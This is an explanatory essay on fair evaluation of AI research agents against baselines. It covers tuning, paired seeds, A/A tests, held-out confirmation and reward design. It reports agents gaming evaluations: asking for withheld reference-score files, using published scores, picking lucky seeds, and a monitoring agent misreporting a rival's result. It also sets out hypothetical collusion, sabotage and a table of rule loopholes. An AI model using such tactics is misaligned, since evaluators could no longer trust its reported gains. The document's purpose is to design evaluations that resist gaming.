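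The last fault in the table is the most serious because inspecting the program can't reveal it. The SGD program can be bug-free, match its published score and be kept under the evaluator's control, yet still be the wrong baseline because most users would choose AdamW. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, an auditing agent with internet access checked the published record and rejected a task because the record to beat was out of date. Someone has to repeat that check whenever the field advances.

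## Making the baseline strong

A correct baseline can still be untuned or out of date. If an agent is rewarded for its margin over the baseline, improving the baseline lowers its reward, so someone else has to tune and update it.

A conventional search program can tune the baseline. It tries many settings and keeps the best by a fixed rule, whichever method it is tuning. It may also tune better than an agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, reports that Ferreira and colleagues found that agents in the autoresearch loop came close to conventional search but didn't match it. However, an agent with no stake in the new method might discover that a different method would make a better baseline, which a search program can't do.

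### Baselines from an agent with no stake

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each study had proposed a deep-learning method, for example to predict how well a compound dissolves or to work out finger forces from neural recordings. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task five separate times, each time writing one script that ran once for up to 30 minutes on four processors, without a GPU or any pretrained model. The agent was asked for "a reasonable baseline model" and had nothing to gain from a low score.

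The agent received the training data with answers and the test inputs without them. The test answers stayed outside its sealed environment, and the harness scored the predictions after that environment closed. The agent's only internet access was a relay to the model's provider, which blocked web searches. In eight attempts across the study, the agent asked for a withheld file of reference scores, but it never found the file.

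Ellington and colleagues then calculated

simple baseline strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

The automatic baseline's strength is scored on a scale where the trivial predictor is at 0% and the published method is at 100%. Each task's score is the median of its attempts. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the automatic baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning method.

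A baseline with a strength of 95% can be close to the published method's error or far from it, depending on the trivial predictor's error. In the carbon-chain energy task, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the published method's is 0.254, so a baseline with an error of 0.80 would have a strength of 95% although its error is about three times the published one. In the solubility task, the trivial predictor's error is 1.10 and the published method's is 0.95, so a strength of 95% requires an error within 1% of the published one. The count of 12 tasks is easier to interpret, because whether a baseline reaches the published score doesn't depend on the trivial predictor.

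The baselines were also not always simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced predictions, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch. Baseline strength was below 50% on six tasks. All six gave the agent raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features, but the agent did well on several other tasks with such inputs. An evaluator therefore can't easily predict which tasks will still have a weak baseline after half an hour of work.

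### Failed attempts, extra compute and visible scores

In the other 23 of the 180 attempts, the script crashed before it wrote any predictions. Nearly all the crashes came from ordinary programming errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape, and the agent had no second run to fix them. Ellington and colleagues left these attempts out of the medians. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%.

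They tested the effect of more computing on nine tasks, four of them from the main set:

| What the agent could do | Mean strength | Could it read the published score? |
|---|---|---|
| One script, 30 minutes | 0.88 | No |
| One script, 150 minutes | 0.88 | For most tasks |
| Five 30-minute scripts, best validation score chosen | 0.90 | No |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 | For most tasks |
| Five hours of revision | 0.96 | For most tasks |

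None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. The longer runs are also hard to compare with the shorter ones, because the task documentation often contained the published score and Ellington and colleagues had removed it only for the first and third rows (see the last column). In two of the five-hour attempts, the agent used published scores to estimate how its own submission would do on the test.

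The same flaw affects the main experiment, where the agent in every attempt read documentation that gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. It probably mattered less there, because the score doesn't reveal the test answers and an agent with a single script can't keep revising until it reaches a target. In a separate experiment without the documentation, the median strength was 0.88 with the paper's text and 0.82 with only the data. Four tasks appeared in both experiments, and the results agreed on three. On the fourth, the finger forces, strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15, because only the documentation included the instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Leaving out such an instruction is an easy way to get a weak baseline.

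Ellington and colleagues compared against published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning methods, so differences in data or computing budget could favour either side. Opus 5 may also have seen some of the papers in training. Still, an evaluator could use the procedure before a research agent starts work. A separate agent would make several attempts, and the evaluator would lock the one with the best validation score as the baseline. In the main experiment, choosing attempts by validation score would have given a mean strength of 0.92, close to the 0.93 from choosing the best in hindsight.

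When the baseline is itself a research agent, an outside benchmark can show whether it is strong. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* ran its human-built baseline agent on FML-bench, where it scored above six outside agents. The comparison left out the agent introduced with FML-bench, and the margins among the leaders were small relative to the variation between seeds. The result shows that the baseline is competitive, but not that it is the best available.

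### Paying a second agent to raise the baseline

Ellington and colleagues' agent had no particular reason to build either a weak or a strong baseline. An evaluator could assign the baseline to a second agent and reward that agent for the baseline's score.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a baseline that scores b₀. A baseline agent raises it to b, while a method agent works separately on a new method that scores m. Their rewards are

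method agent: m − b

baseline agent: k × (b − b₀)

where k is the baseline agent's reward per point. In the earlier example, the new method scored 72, and raising the baseline from 65 to 70 cost a single agent 5 points of reward. With two agents, the same repair earns the baseline agent 5k, whatever the new method scores. It should make every repair it can find that costs less than k per point in effort, so the remaining shortfall consists of faults that it missed or that cost more to fix. The method agent can't touch the baseline and can increase its reward only by raising m.

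The baseline agent's reward shouldn't depend on m, the new method's margin over the baseline. If its reward rose as the margin shrank, the agent would benefit from sabotaging the new method. Both scores also have to come from the evaluator's own runs on a held-out test. Otherwise the baseline agent could pick lucky seeds or train on test data, and the inflated baseline would hide a real improvement.

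Rewarding a baseline agent for measured points also avoids having to judge its complaints, because a claimed fault earns nothing unless fixing it raises the score. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5 was asked mainly to find flaws in the simulation. Of the 39 it claimed, 13 were true, 15 were false alarms and 11 were acceptable limits of a simulation. None of the true flaws affected the scoring evidence or a key decision. *AlphaLab* (2026), a research system in which a fresh agent criticises the evaluation code, has to cap the number of rounds because a model told to find problems keeps finding them.

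*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes an arrangement that uses fewer resources, in which the agent that produced an analysis also tries to refute it. This can catch honest mistakes, but an agent rewarded for its margin over the baseline would still lose reward whenever its criticism improved the baseline.

### Collusion, copied ideas and unequal skill

The two agents might cooperate, especially if a developer trains one model in both roles on their combined reward. Whether they gain by leaving the baseline at 65 depends on k:

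| Reward per baseline point (k) | Combined reward, baseline left at 65 | Combined reward, baseline repaired to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 |

With k = 0.5, the pair earns more by leaving the fault alone. With k = 1, the repair doesn't change their total, so they would skip it to save effort. With k = 2, they would make the repair, but they would earn even more, 14, if the method agent gave away its idea and the baseline scored 72 as a result. No value of k prevents both kinds of collusion, so the evaluator also has to keep the agents from communicating and train them on separate rewards.

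The baseline agent may copy the new idea even if the two agents don't cooperate. If it can see that the method agent has added momentum to SGD, it can add momentum to the baseline and call this tuning. It then earns 7k instead of 5k, and the reported margin falls to zero although momentum is worth two points. To prevent this, the evaluator can freeze the baseline before anyone discloses the new method, and limit the baseline agent to declared kinds of change, such as bug fixes and new settings. In the momentum example, γ has to stay at 0. But if the baseline agent is allowed to use the published literature and finds momentum there by itself, the margin should be zero, because the method agent hasn't discovered anything.

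When one agent is more skilled than the other, the comparison favors the method the stronger agent works on. For example, if agent X gets three more points than agent Y out of any method, the new method's margin over the baseline is three points too high when X works on the new method and three points too low when X works on the baseline. Swapping the agents and averaging the two margins removes this error if X's advantage is the same for both methods. The second comparison needs fresh copies of the agents, because an agent that has worked on the new method could carry the idea over to the baseline. Using the same model on both sides also helps, but the model may be better at working with an established method than a new one.

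No published experiment appears to reward one agent for raising the baseline that another has to beat. The closest is CHASE, a method in *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) for improving the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. One agent, the Proposer, edits this setup. Another, the Challenger, tries to shrink the Proposer's gain over the original setup by changing how the test presents its tasks, without changing the tasks themselves. If the gain also shrinks on fresh tasks, later edits have to keep their gain under that change too.

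In the first round on a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the Challenger changed the format of the search results. The Proposer's edit had gained 8.16 points before the change but lost 5.10 after it, so the system dropped the edit. On 21 programming tasks, a similar change cut the gain of a rival method, HarnessEvolve, from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. That comparison favours CHASE, which had already found this change on other tasks and used it to select edits. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few tasks.

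CHASE shows that an agent told to attack a gain can find real weaknesses in it. But its Challenger attacks the measurement effect on the new method's side and doesn't improve the baseline. No one has yet tested whether a baseline agent would find more faults than an ordinary agent with careful instructions.

### The ratchet

In some research loops, each accepted improvement becomes the next baseline, so the baseline gets stronger over time. The agent has already worked hard on that baseline, because it was recently the agent's own new method, and the agent can't claim credit for the same gain twice.

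The ratchet doesn't correct for a weak first baseline, because the total gain still includes whatever the agent gained by fixing that baseline's faults. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes about a hundred experiments by one agent over ten weeks. The agent began with a weak image classifier, and a single early idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. That idea may have been good, but the total gain is little evidence of what the other ninety-odd experiments achieved.

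A ratchet can also preserve a lucky score as the baseline. Suppose the current version has a true score of 70 but was accepted on a run that scored 71, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new edit with a true score of 70.5 has only a 16% chance of beating the recorded 71. The harness has then accepted a change that may be useless and will probably reject a useful one. If it instead reruns the current version on a new seed alongside the edit and compares the two new scores, the edit's chance of winning rises to 76%.

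*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of autoresearch to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", because the loss either fell or didn't. But a fall in the loss doesn't show that the edit caused it. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language models that repeatedly revised their own prompts and kept any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. In runs with no real improvement available, the models accepted 13 to 21 revisions, and 72–100% of these brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The weakest model ended up 4.9 percentage points worse than it began.

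ZayxShawn's remedy is to test each revision with a series of bets. The current and revised versions answer the same problems. The revision wins a bet when only it gets a problem right and loses one when only the current version does; other problems don't count. The stake starts at 1, grows by half with each win and halves with each loss. The revision replaces the current version only if the stake reaches 20. A revision that is no better wins at most half the bets on average, so its stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20.

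With this rule, the models accepted fewer than one revision per run when there was nothing to gain. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement, they accepted only that one. But the rule misses some smaller gains. When the available improvement was about 18 points, it captured 14 on average, while the keep-if-better rule captured all 18 along with some useless changes. The one-in-twenty limit also applies to each revision separately, so a hundred useless revisions could still lead to five false acceptances on average.

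Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins, so if each bet were a pair of training runs, a night of about a hundred autoresearch runs could confirm at most six ideas. A compromise that takes fewer runs is to let the agent search with single runs and apply the strict test only before a change becomes the official baseline. The agent shouldn't decide whether a change becomes the baseline. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a separate control program stopped an agent from finishing with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. The program also prolonged another run, which still ended with the baseline as its answer, so the extra searching didn't produce a false win.

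### Young ideas

A common objection to strong baselines is that they eliminate new ideas too early. A method tuned for years may score 70, while a new one scores 68 in its first week but could eventually reach 73. A loop that discards everything below 70 will drop the new method before it can improve.

The objection has some support. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent preferred small, safe changes, which they attribute mainly to the rule that it had to keep or discard each change immediately. They studied a single run and didn't try another rule, so their explanation is plausible but not established. But such a rule does, by design, reject any idea that makes results worse before it improves them.

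The solution is to judge separately whether an idea is promising and whether it is better than the baseline. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program, even if nothing goes wrong, and uses it to generate more inputs. It reports a bug only when the program crashes or fails another check. In research, signs of progress can likewise guide the next experiments, but only a result that passes a protected test counts as a discovery.

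An idea that scores 68 might deserve more computing time because its score is still rising with each round of tuning, or because it beats an untuned version of the baseline. Comparing it with the untuned version does no harm here, as long as nobody reports the result as a win over the best existing method. The idea counts as "better than the baseline" only once it scores above 70 on the held-out test.

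An evaluator can reserve part of the computing budget for ideas that still trail the leading one. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a fixed allowance for bold ideas and separate branches where a design can develop without beating the current best at every step. They also suggest retesting accepted changes when the models or datasets get larger, but they offer all of these as hypotheses. He et al. tried their approach in a simulated physics environment, where an agent that tracked its intermediate progress found a hidden law that agents optimising a score missed. They too leave the broader tests to future work.

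Part of the objection remains, because an agent rewarded only for proven wins will favour ideas likely to win soon, however much computing time it has for others. Rewarding the agent for promising ideas would create a new score to exploit, so a promising idea should get more experiments but no reward. A person may also have to assign some of the long shots. A weak baseline wouldn't solve this, because it makes winning easier for every idea, including small, safe changes and changes that do nothing.

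## Rules for a fair comparison

Suppose an agent has added momentum to SGD, and the evaluator has a correct, well-tuned SGD program to compare it with. Momentum can still win unfairly if it gets more tries, more computing time or an easier test. An evaluator can prevent most of this by following seven steps in order:

1. Choose the metric and the rule for declaring a win before any results come in.
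2. Give both methods the same budget for tuning and training.
3. Run both on the same hardware, and start and stop the clock at the same points.
4. Run both on the same seeds and compare them seed by seed.
5. Run an A/A test, which compares the baseline with an identical copy of itself and should show no gain.
6. Limit the number of attempts, or count them and raise the bar to match.
7. Confirm the winner once on a held-out test.

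### The metric and the winning rule

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers and other training algorithms, measures how long an algorithm takes to train each of several models to a fixed target score. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports results for 13 submissions on nine tasks. The Muon optimizer came sixth, but would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. Measuring training steps instead of time also changes the ranking, favouring methods that make good progress per step but take longer over each one. An agent that chose the target and metric after seeing the results could often find a combination that makes its own method win.

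The winning rule should state the number of runs as well as the margin, for example that momentum must beat SGD by at least 0.5 points on average over eight runs. Otherwise the agent can keep adding runs and stop when it is ahead. If the agent adds runs in ten equal batches and applies a test with a 5% false positive rate to all the runs so far after each batch, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

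### Equal tuning

Tuning can be done fairly in more than one way, so *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, set up two separate competitions. In one, submitters name a range for each setting, and the organisers try a few combinations from those ranges. In the other, any tuning must happen during the timed run.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's first round. In the track with outside tuning, the organisers tried five combinations of settings per task and kept the fastest. They did this five times with different seeds and scored the median. The repeats matter because several submissions reached the target for one image classifier at least once, but only one did so in most of its five repeats. The winner of the other track, where tuning counted towards the measured time,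 would have ranked only eighth in the track with outside tuning.

In the 2026 study, the size of the tuning budget decided which optimizer was best. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers and scored them by average speed, estimating the finishing times of some runs that had not reached the target:

| Optimizer | Settings to tune | Best single combination for all nine tasks | Best combination for each task |
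|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW, a variant of AdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon did best with tuning for each task, NAdamW with one hyperparameter combination for all tasks, and DiLoCo with a budget of five combinations or fewer. An evaluator should therefore choose the tuning budget that users are likely to have, and report it.

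Tuning can also make an idea look good when it isn't in use. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The submission under that name came second, but it was set to phase in the new average over 500,000 steps, and the tasks take only roughly 8,000 to 113,000. It was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the new average came twelfth. Running the second-placed submission with the new average switched off would have shown that the new average contributed almost nothing.

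An evaluator comparing research agents has to decide what counts as equal effort. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per task. They did not limit how long an agent could think between experiments, so average use ranged from 0.93 to 2.29 million tokens. The simple autoresearch loop scored 0.192, and the much more elaborate tree search of The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.193. This is a tie, because results on single tasks often varied by several hundredths between repeats. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the agents' own editors and other tools may have made the agents perform worse than they normally would.

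### The same machine and the same clock

AlgoPerf accepts programs in two machine-learning libraries, JAX and PyTorch. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues found that the same task could run up to 60% slower in one library than in the other until they rewrote the code to use newer features, which brought most gaps within 12%. The libraries also start some network layers with different random weights by default. An agent that writes its method in one library and takes the baseline from another could therefore report a gain that comes from the library rather than the method.

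The evaluator also has to say what a measurement includes. For timing, the rules should state whether data preparation and compilation count, which would have settled the dispute over Fable's prepared images in the CIFAR-10 speedrun. File size needs a similar rule. One task in Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, a benchmark of AI research tasks, is to compress 100 MB of Wikipedia. The score counts the archive and everything needed to unpack it, so an agent gains nothing by storing part of the text in the unpacking program.

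If a GPU slows down as it warms up, running all the SGD trials first favours SGD. Alternating SGD trials with trials of the other method spreads the slowdown over both.

### Paired seeds

Some seeds produce an easy order of training examples or a good set of starting weights, and both methods may benefit. Running both methods on the same seeds and subtracting the results seed by seed removes this shared luck. If single runs of each method have variance σ² and the correlation between paired runs is ρ, then

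variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate seeds, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2σ². If sharing seeds raises ρ to 0.9, the variance falls to 0.2σ², so the evaluator needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, estimating the gain with a standard error of 0.1 points takes 50 runs of each method on separate seeds, but 5 of each on shared seeds.

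The best evidence that agents can use this comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The company tested 18 models as research agents in 153 runs of up to eight days each. The agents had to change the optimizer and related settings so that a small GPT model reached a given validation loss in as few training steps as possible. The instructions slightly overestimated the noise, and agents measured it themselves in 62 of about 100 runs. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a program on the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did. Several models then rebuilt their screening around shared seeds.

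Low noise between identical runs doesn't guarantee a high correlation between different methods. A seed that helps SGD may not help momentum, and if the new method draws extra random numbers, the same seed no longer gives the same data order. The evaluator should measure ρ on a few pairs before relying on it. If ρ is near zero, pairing does no harm but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

### A/A tests

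An A/A test runs the whole comparison on two copies of the baseline, with one labelled as the new method. Any consistent gain must come from the procedure, such as always running the second program on a warmer GPU. If the rule for declaring a win is meant to produce a false win 5% of the time, 20 A/A comparisons should produce about one. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the evaluator should then look for a fault in the procedure. The test can't detect a badly tuned baseline, because both copies would be equally badly tuned.

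Some agents have come up with this test themselves. In another of Vals AI's tasks, agents had to improve an AI judge that grades web apps. Qwen 3.8 Max noticed that identical versions of its judge received different scores, so it began submitting unchanged copies between its candidates to measure the noise. It then rejected several changes that had looked like improvements. Three final evaluations of its finished judge gave 73.2%, 74.6% and 70.7%. On the leaderboard, five other models are within two points of Qwen's average, so the order of these six means little.

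Similarly, two of Prime Intellect's runs with the same model and setup ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The final records of Claude Opus 5 (2,920 steps) and the better of two Kimi K3 setups (2,930) differ by only 10 steps, and each is the best of several runs. The data are enough to separate the leading models from the weakest, but not to rank these two.

### The bar in the nanoGPT runs

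To claim a record, an agent in Prime Intellect's experiment had to train its program on eight fixed seeds. A frozen checking program accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859. The target was 3.28, and with that margin, a program that only matched the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had exploited their freedom to choose it.

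One in a thousand is strict for one claim but less so for many. If an agent submits 100 worthless candidates, each with a true loss of exactly 3.28, the chance of at least one false record is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A small correction fixes this. If the noise follows a bell curve, lowering the bar from 3.27859 to about 3.2783 brings the chance back to 1%. But the evaluator has to know the number of attempts, and shouldn't rely on an agent to report it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an account of earlier runs, describes a monitoring agent based on Claude that compared Claude's progress with that of OpenAI's Codex. The agent gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had reached 2,949. It had skipped the better run because Codex hadn't committed it to the shared code, but it included uncommitted work by Claude.

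The starting program had to pass the same check. The contest's public leaderboard lists it at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's bar it needed 3,290. The best human result, 2,600 steps, was a claim still awaiting acceptance. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps, and the share of the gap it closed depends on which baseline figure is used:

(3,290 − 3,234) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 8.1%

(3,250 − 3,234) / (3,250 − 2,600) = 2.5%

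The 8.1% figure is fairer to the agent because GPT-5.5's program and the baseline passed the same test. The 2.5% figure compares an agent's result under one passing standard with a baseline under another, and the difference between the standards (40 steps) is larger than the apparent gain (16 steps).

But the 8.1% has a similar flaw, because the human record did not go through Prime Intellect's check. If the record also needed 40 more steps, GPT-5.5's share would rise from 8.1% to 8.6%, and that of the best model, Claude Fable 5, would rise from 81.7% to 86.8%. Prime Intellect describes its rule as close to the leaderboard's, so the extra 40 steps need an explanation, such as a baseline shortfall or different seeds, hardware or numbers of runs.

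### Confirmation on a held-out test

The best score so far can never get worse, so a chart of it suggests progress even when there is none. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up a record-holding program from another nanoGPT contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, neither program was faster than the baseline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still showed significant gains when retested.

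A held-out test can use new seeds, new data or new tasks. New seeds would fix a weakness in Prime Intellect's check, because an agent that knows its program will always be tested on the same eight seeds can select changes that happen to work well on those seeds. New tasks are a harder test. In AlgoPerf's first round, the organisers altered some tasks after submissions had closed, for example by changing a model's activation function. A submission that failed an altered task lost its score on the original. The altered tasks made little difference to the ranking, and Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommended dropping them to save compute. They also noted that the prospect of altered tasks may have discouraged submitters from fitting their methods to the known ones.

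Zou and colleagues did not take this last step. After seeing how the six agents performed, they designed a seventh that starts with the autoresearch loop and explores more widely when progress stalls. It scored 0.208, the best result so far, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks they had used to come up with the design. They would need to test it on new tasks to find out whether the advantage is general.

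### Nine agents against two researchers

Equal effort is hardest to define when the baseline is a person's work. Wen and colleagues had nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. After five days, or 800 cumulative agent-hours, the agents' best method closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and closed 23%.

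At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were closer. The agents cost about $18,000, including computing. The researchers' time would cost $16,800, excluding computing, at the $150 an hour METR uses for a skilled programmer in its nanoGPT study.

The difference in what the two sides were allowed to do is more serious. The researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent anything. The agents could also submit to the test as often as they liked and see each score, so the test was no longer held out. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next generation. Another method, which scored 0.93, combined 16 separately trained models. A baseline would need the same freedom before the difference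 in scores could be credited to the agents' ideas.

The transfer tests are better evidence because the agents had not developed their methods on the new data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues allowed new settings for each dataset but no changes to the methods.

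Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no significant improvement. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78.

The study is evidence that a team of agents, given an automatic score and about $18,000, can find a method that clearly beats four tuned older methods on small models, and that at least one such method carries over to other datasets. Neither the study nor the later comparison with ideas from 28 people shows that agents are better researchers than people with the same task and the same access to test scores.

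METR proposes a more informative comparison: plotting improvement against total spending for both people and agents. The curves cross at the agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which the agent is better value and above which people are. For the nanoGPT contest, METR estimated horizons from $0 to $3,000. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI judge's estimates of how long human improvements took.

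### What to reward

An evaluator who rewards the agent's margin over the baseline gives it a reason to leave faults alone, even if every comparison follows the seven steps. Take the earlier example, in which the new method scores 72 and a faulty baseline scores 65 but would score 70 after a repair. The table shows what the agent earns under four reward rules:

| Reward | Agent leaves the fault | Agent reports the fault |
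|---|---|---|
| Margin over the baseline | 7 | 2 |
| Margin over the baseline, but nothing for margins below 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed anchors: 0 for a score of 65, 0.5 for 75 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin, plus 1.2 for each point added to the baseline | 7 | 8 |

Scoring against fixed reference points means an agent isn't penalized for honesty, because its reward depends only on its own method's score. Vals AI gives 0 for matching the starting program, 0.5 for matching a reference result and 1 for reaching a theoretical best. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, uses a similar scale. When a metric has a known best value, the benchmark counts each halving of the remaining error as equal progress. If the baseline is 80% accurate and the reference is 90% accurate, an agent earns 0.5 for reaching 90% and 0.67 for reaching 95%.

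The meaning of an anchor depends on the result it is based on. In Vals AI's language-model task, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.54, above the reference. But the reference comes from a 2019 paper whose model trained for 175 hours on an older chip, while the agents' programs trained for 30 minutes on a modern one. The score is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show that Fable's method is better than the 2019 method.

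Both benchmarks also have a minimum score of zero, so a risky change that fails scores the same as no change. In Vals AI's post-training task, the original model scored 35.38%. Kimi K3 found that its trained versions were worse and submitted the original unchanged, while GPT-5.5 submitted a model that scored 1.50%. Both received 0. Negative rewards would distinguish these submissions, and would also stop a useless change from earning a positive reward on average through noise.

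Bespoke Labs' main measure averages the hidden-test reward over 24 hours, so a reward of 0.4 counts as 0.3 if the agent reaches it after six hours and as 0.1 after eighteen. This rewards fast progress, but it also penalizes an agent for spending an early hour checking the baseline.

Refusing to reward gains within the noise removes the incentive to repeat runs until one gets lucky. *record submissions*, the rules for OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, requires a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005, with less than a 1% probability that the improvement is due to chance. But such a threshold gives an agent more reason to hide a fault in the baseline, because its gain over the corrected baseline may earn nothing, as the second row of the table shows. It also tempts an agent whose gain falls just short to try again. A smoother rule would reward the lower end of the gain's confidence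 interval. An agent with a real gain could then raise its reward by running more seeds.

Rewarding baseline repairs is the only rule in the table that gives the agent a larger reward for reporting the fault than for not reporting it. The evaluator still publishes the true gain of 2 points and rewards the repair separately. But at 1.2 per point, the agent would get an even larger reward by passing off its new method as a repair, so the evaluator has to limit the reward to fixes for confirmed bugs and missing tuning. The agent also must not have written the baseline, or it could plant faults to find later. Vals AI and Bespoke Labs score only what the agent submits, so neither rewards reports of baseline faults.

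### Loopholes

An agent under pressure to win could follow the wording of each rule and still gain an unfair advantage:

| Rule | How an agent could get around it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric | Improve the metric by using far more memory, or by worsening something else it leaves out | Set limits on these as well |
| Equal tuning | Find good settings in uncounted runs, then declare a narrow range around them | Count all earlier runs |
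| Same clock | Move work to before the clock starts | Time the whole program from launch |
| Paired seeds | Choose changes that suit the known seeds | Use new seeds for the final test |
| A/A test | Repeat it and report only a clean result | Have the harness run it and keep every result |
| Counted attempts | Spread attempts over several agents | Count attempts for the whole project |
| Held-out test | Submit several finalists and report the best | Accept one finalist, once |

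Exceptions to a rule need the same scrutiny as the rule itself. Parameter Golf waives its requirement for statistical evidence when a change only makes the code run faster, so an agent could avoid the requirement by describing a change to the training method as a speed improvement.

### Computing costs and missed improvements

Following these rules takes a lot of compute. Scoring the 18 submissions to AlgoPerf's first round took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues estimate that running three repeats instead of five would cut this by 40% and still give reliable results.

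A strict threshold also rejects real improvements. Prime Intellect's margin implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. A program with a true loss of 3.279 beats the target of 3.28, but it would pass the eight-run check only about 18% of the time. With 32 runs and the same one-in-a-thousand limit on the chance of passing by luck, it would pass about 90% of the time, but the check would take four times the compute.

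Testing ideas in stages reduces the number of runs. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes giving each idea one run, which eliminated about a third of them, and then giving most of the rest eight. For 100 ideas, this takes about 640 runs instead of 800. The most successful agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment added a middle stage, testing borderline ideas on three seeds before running eight.

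Early tests that use little compute can also be unfair to the new method. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when the loss might still have dropped further. In the August experiment, Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Strong agents went back to rejected ideas after the program had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record this way, by retuning a setting it had given up on.
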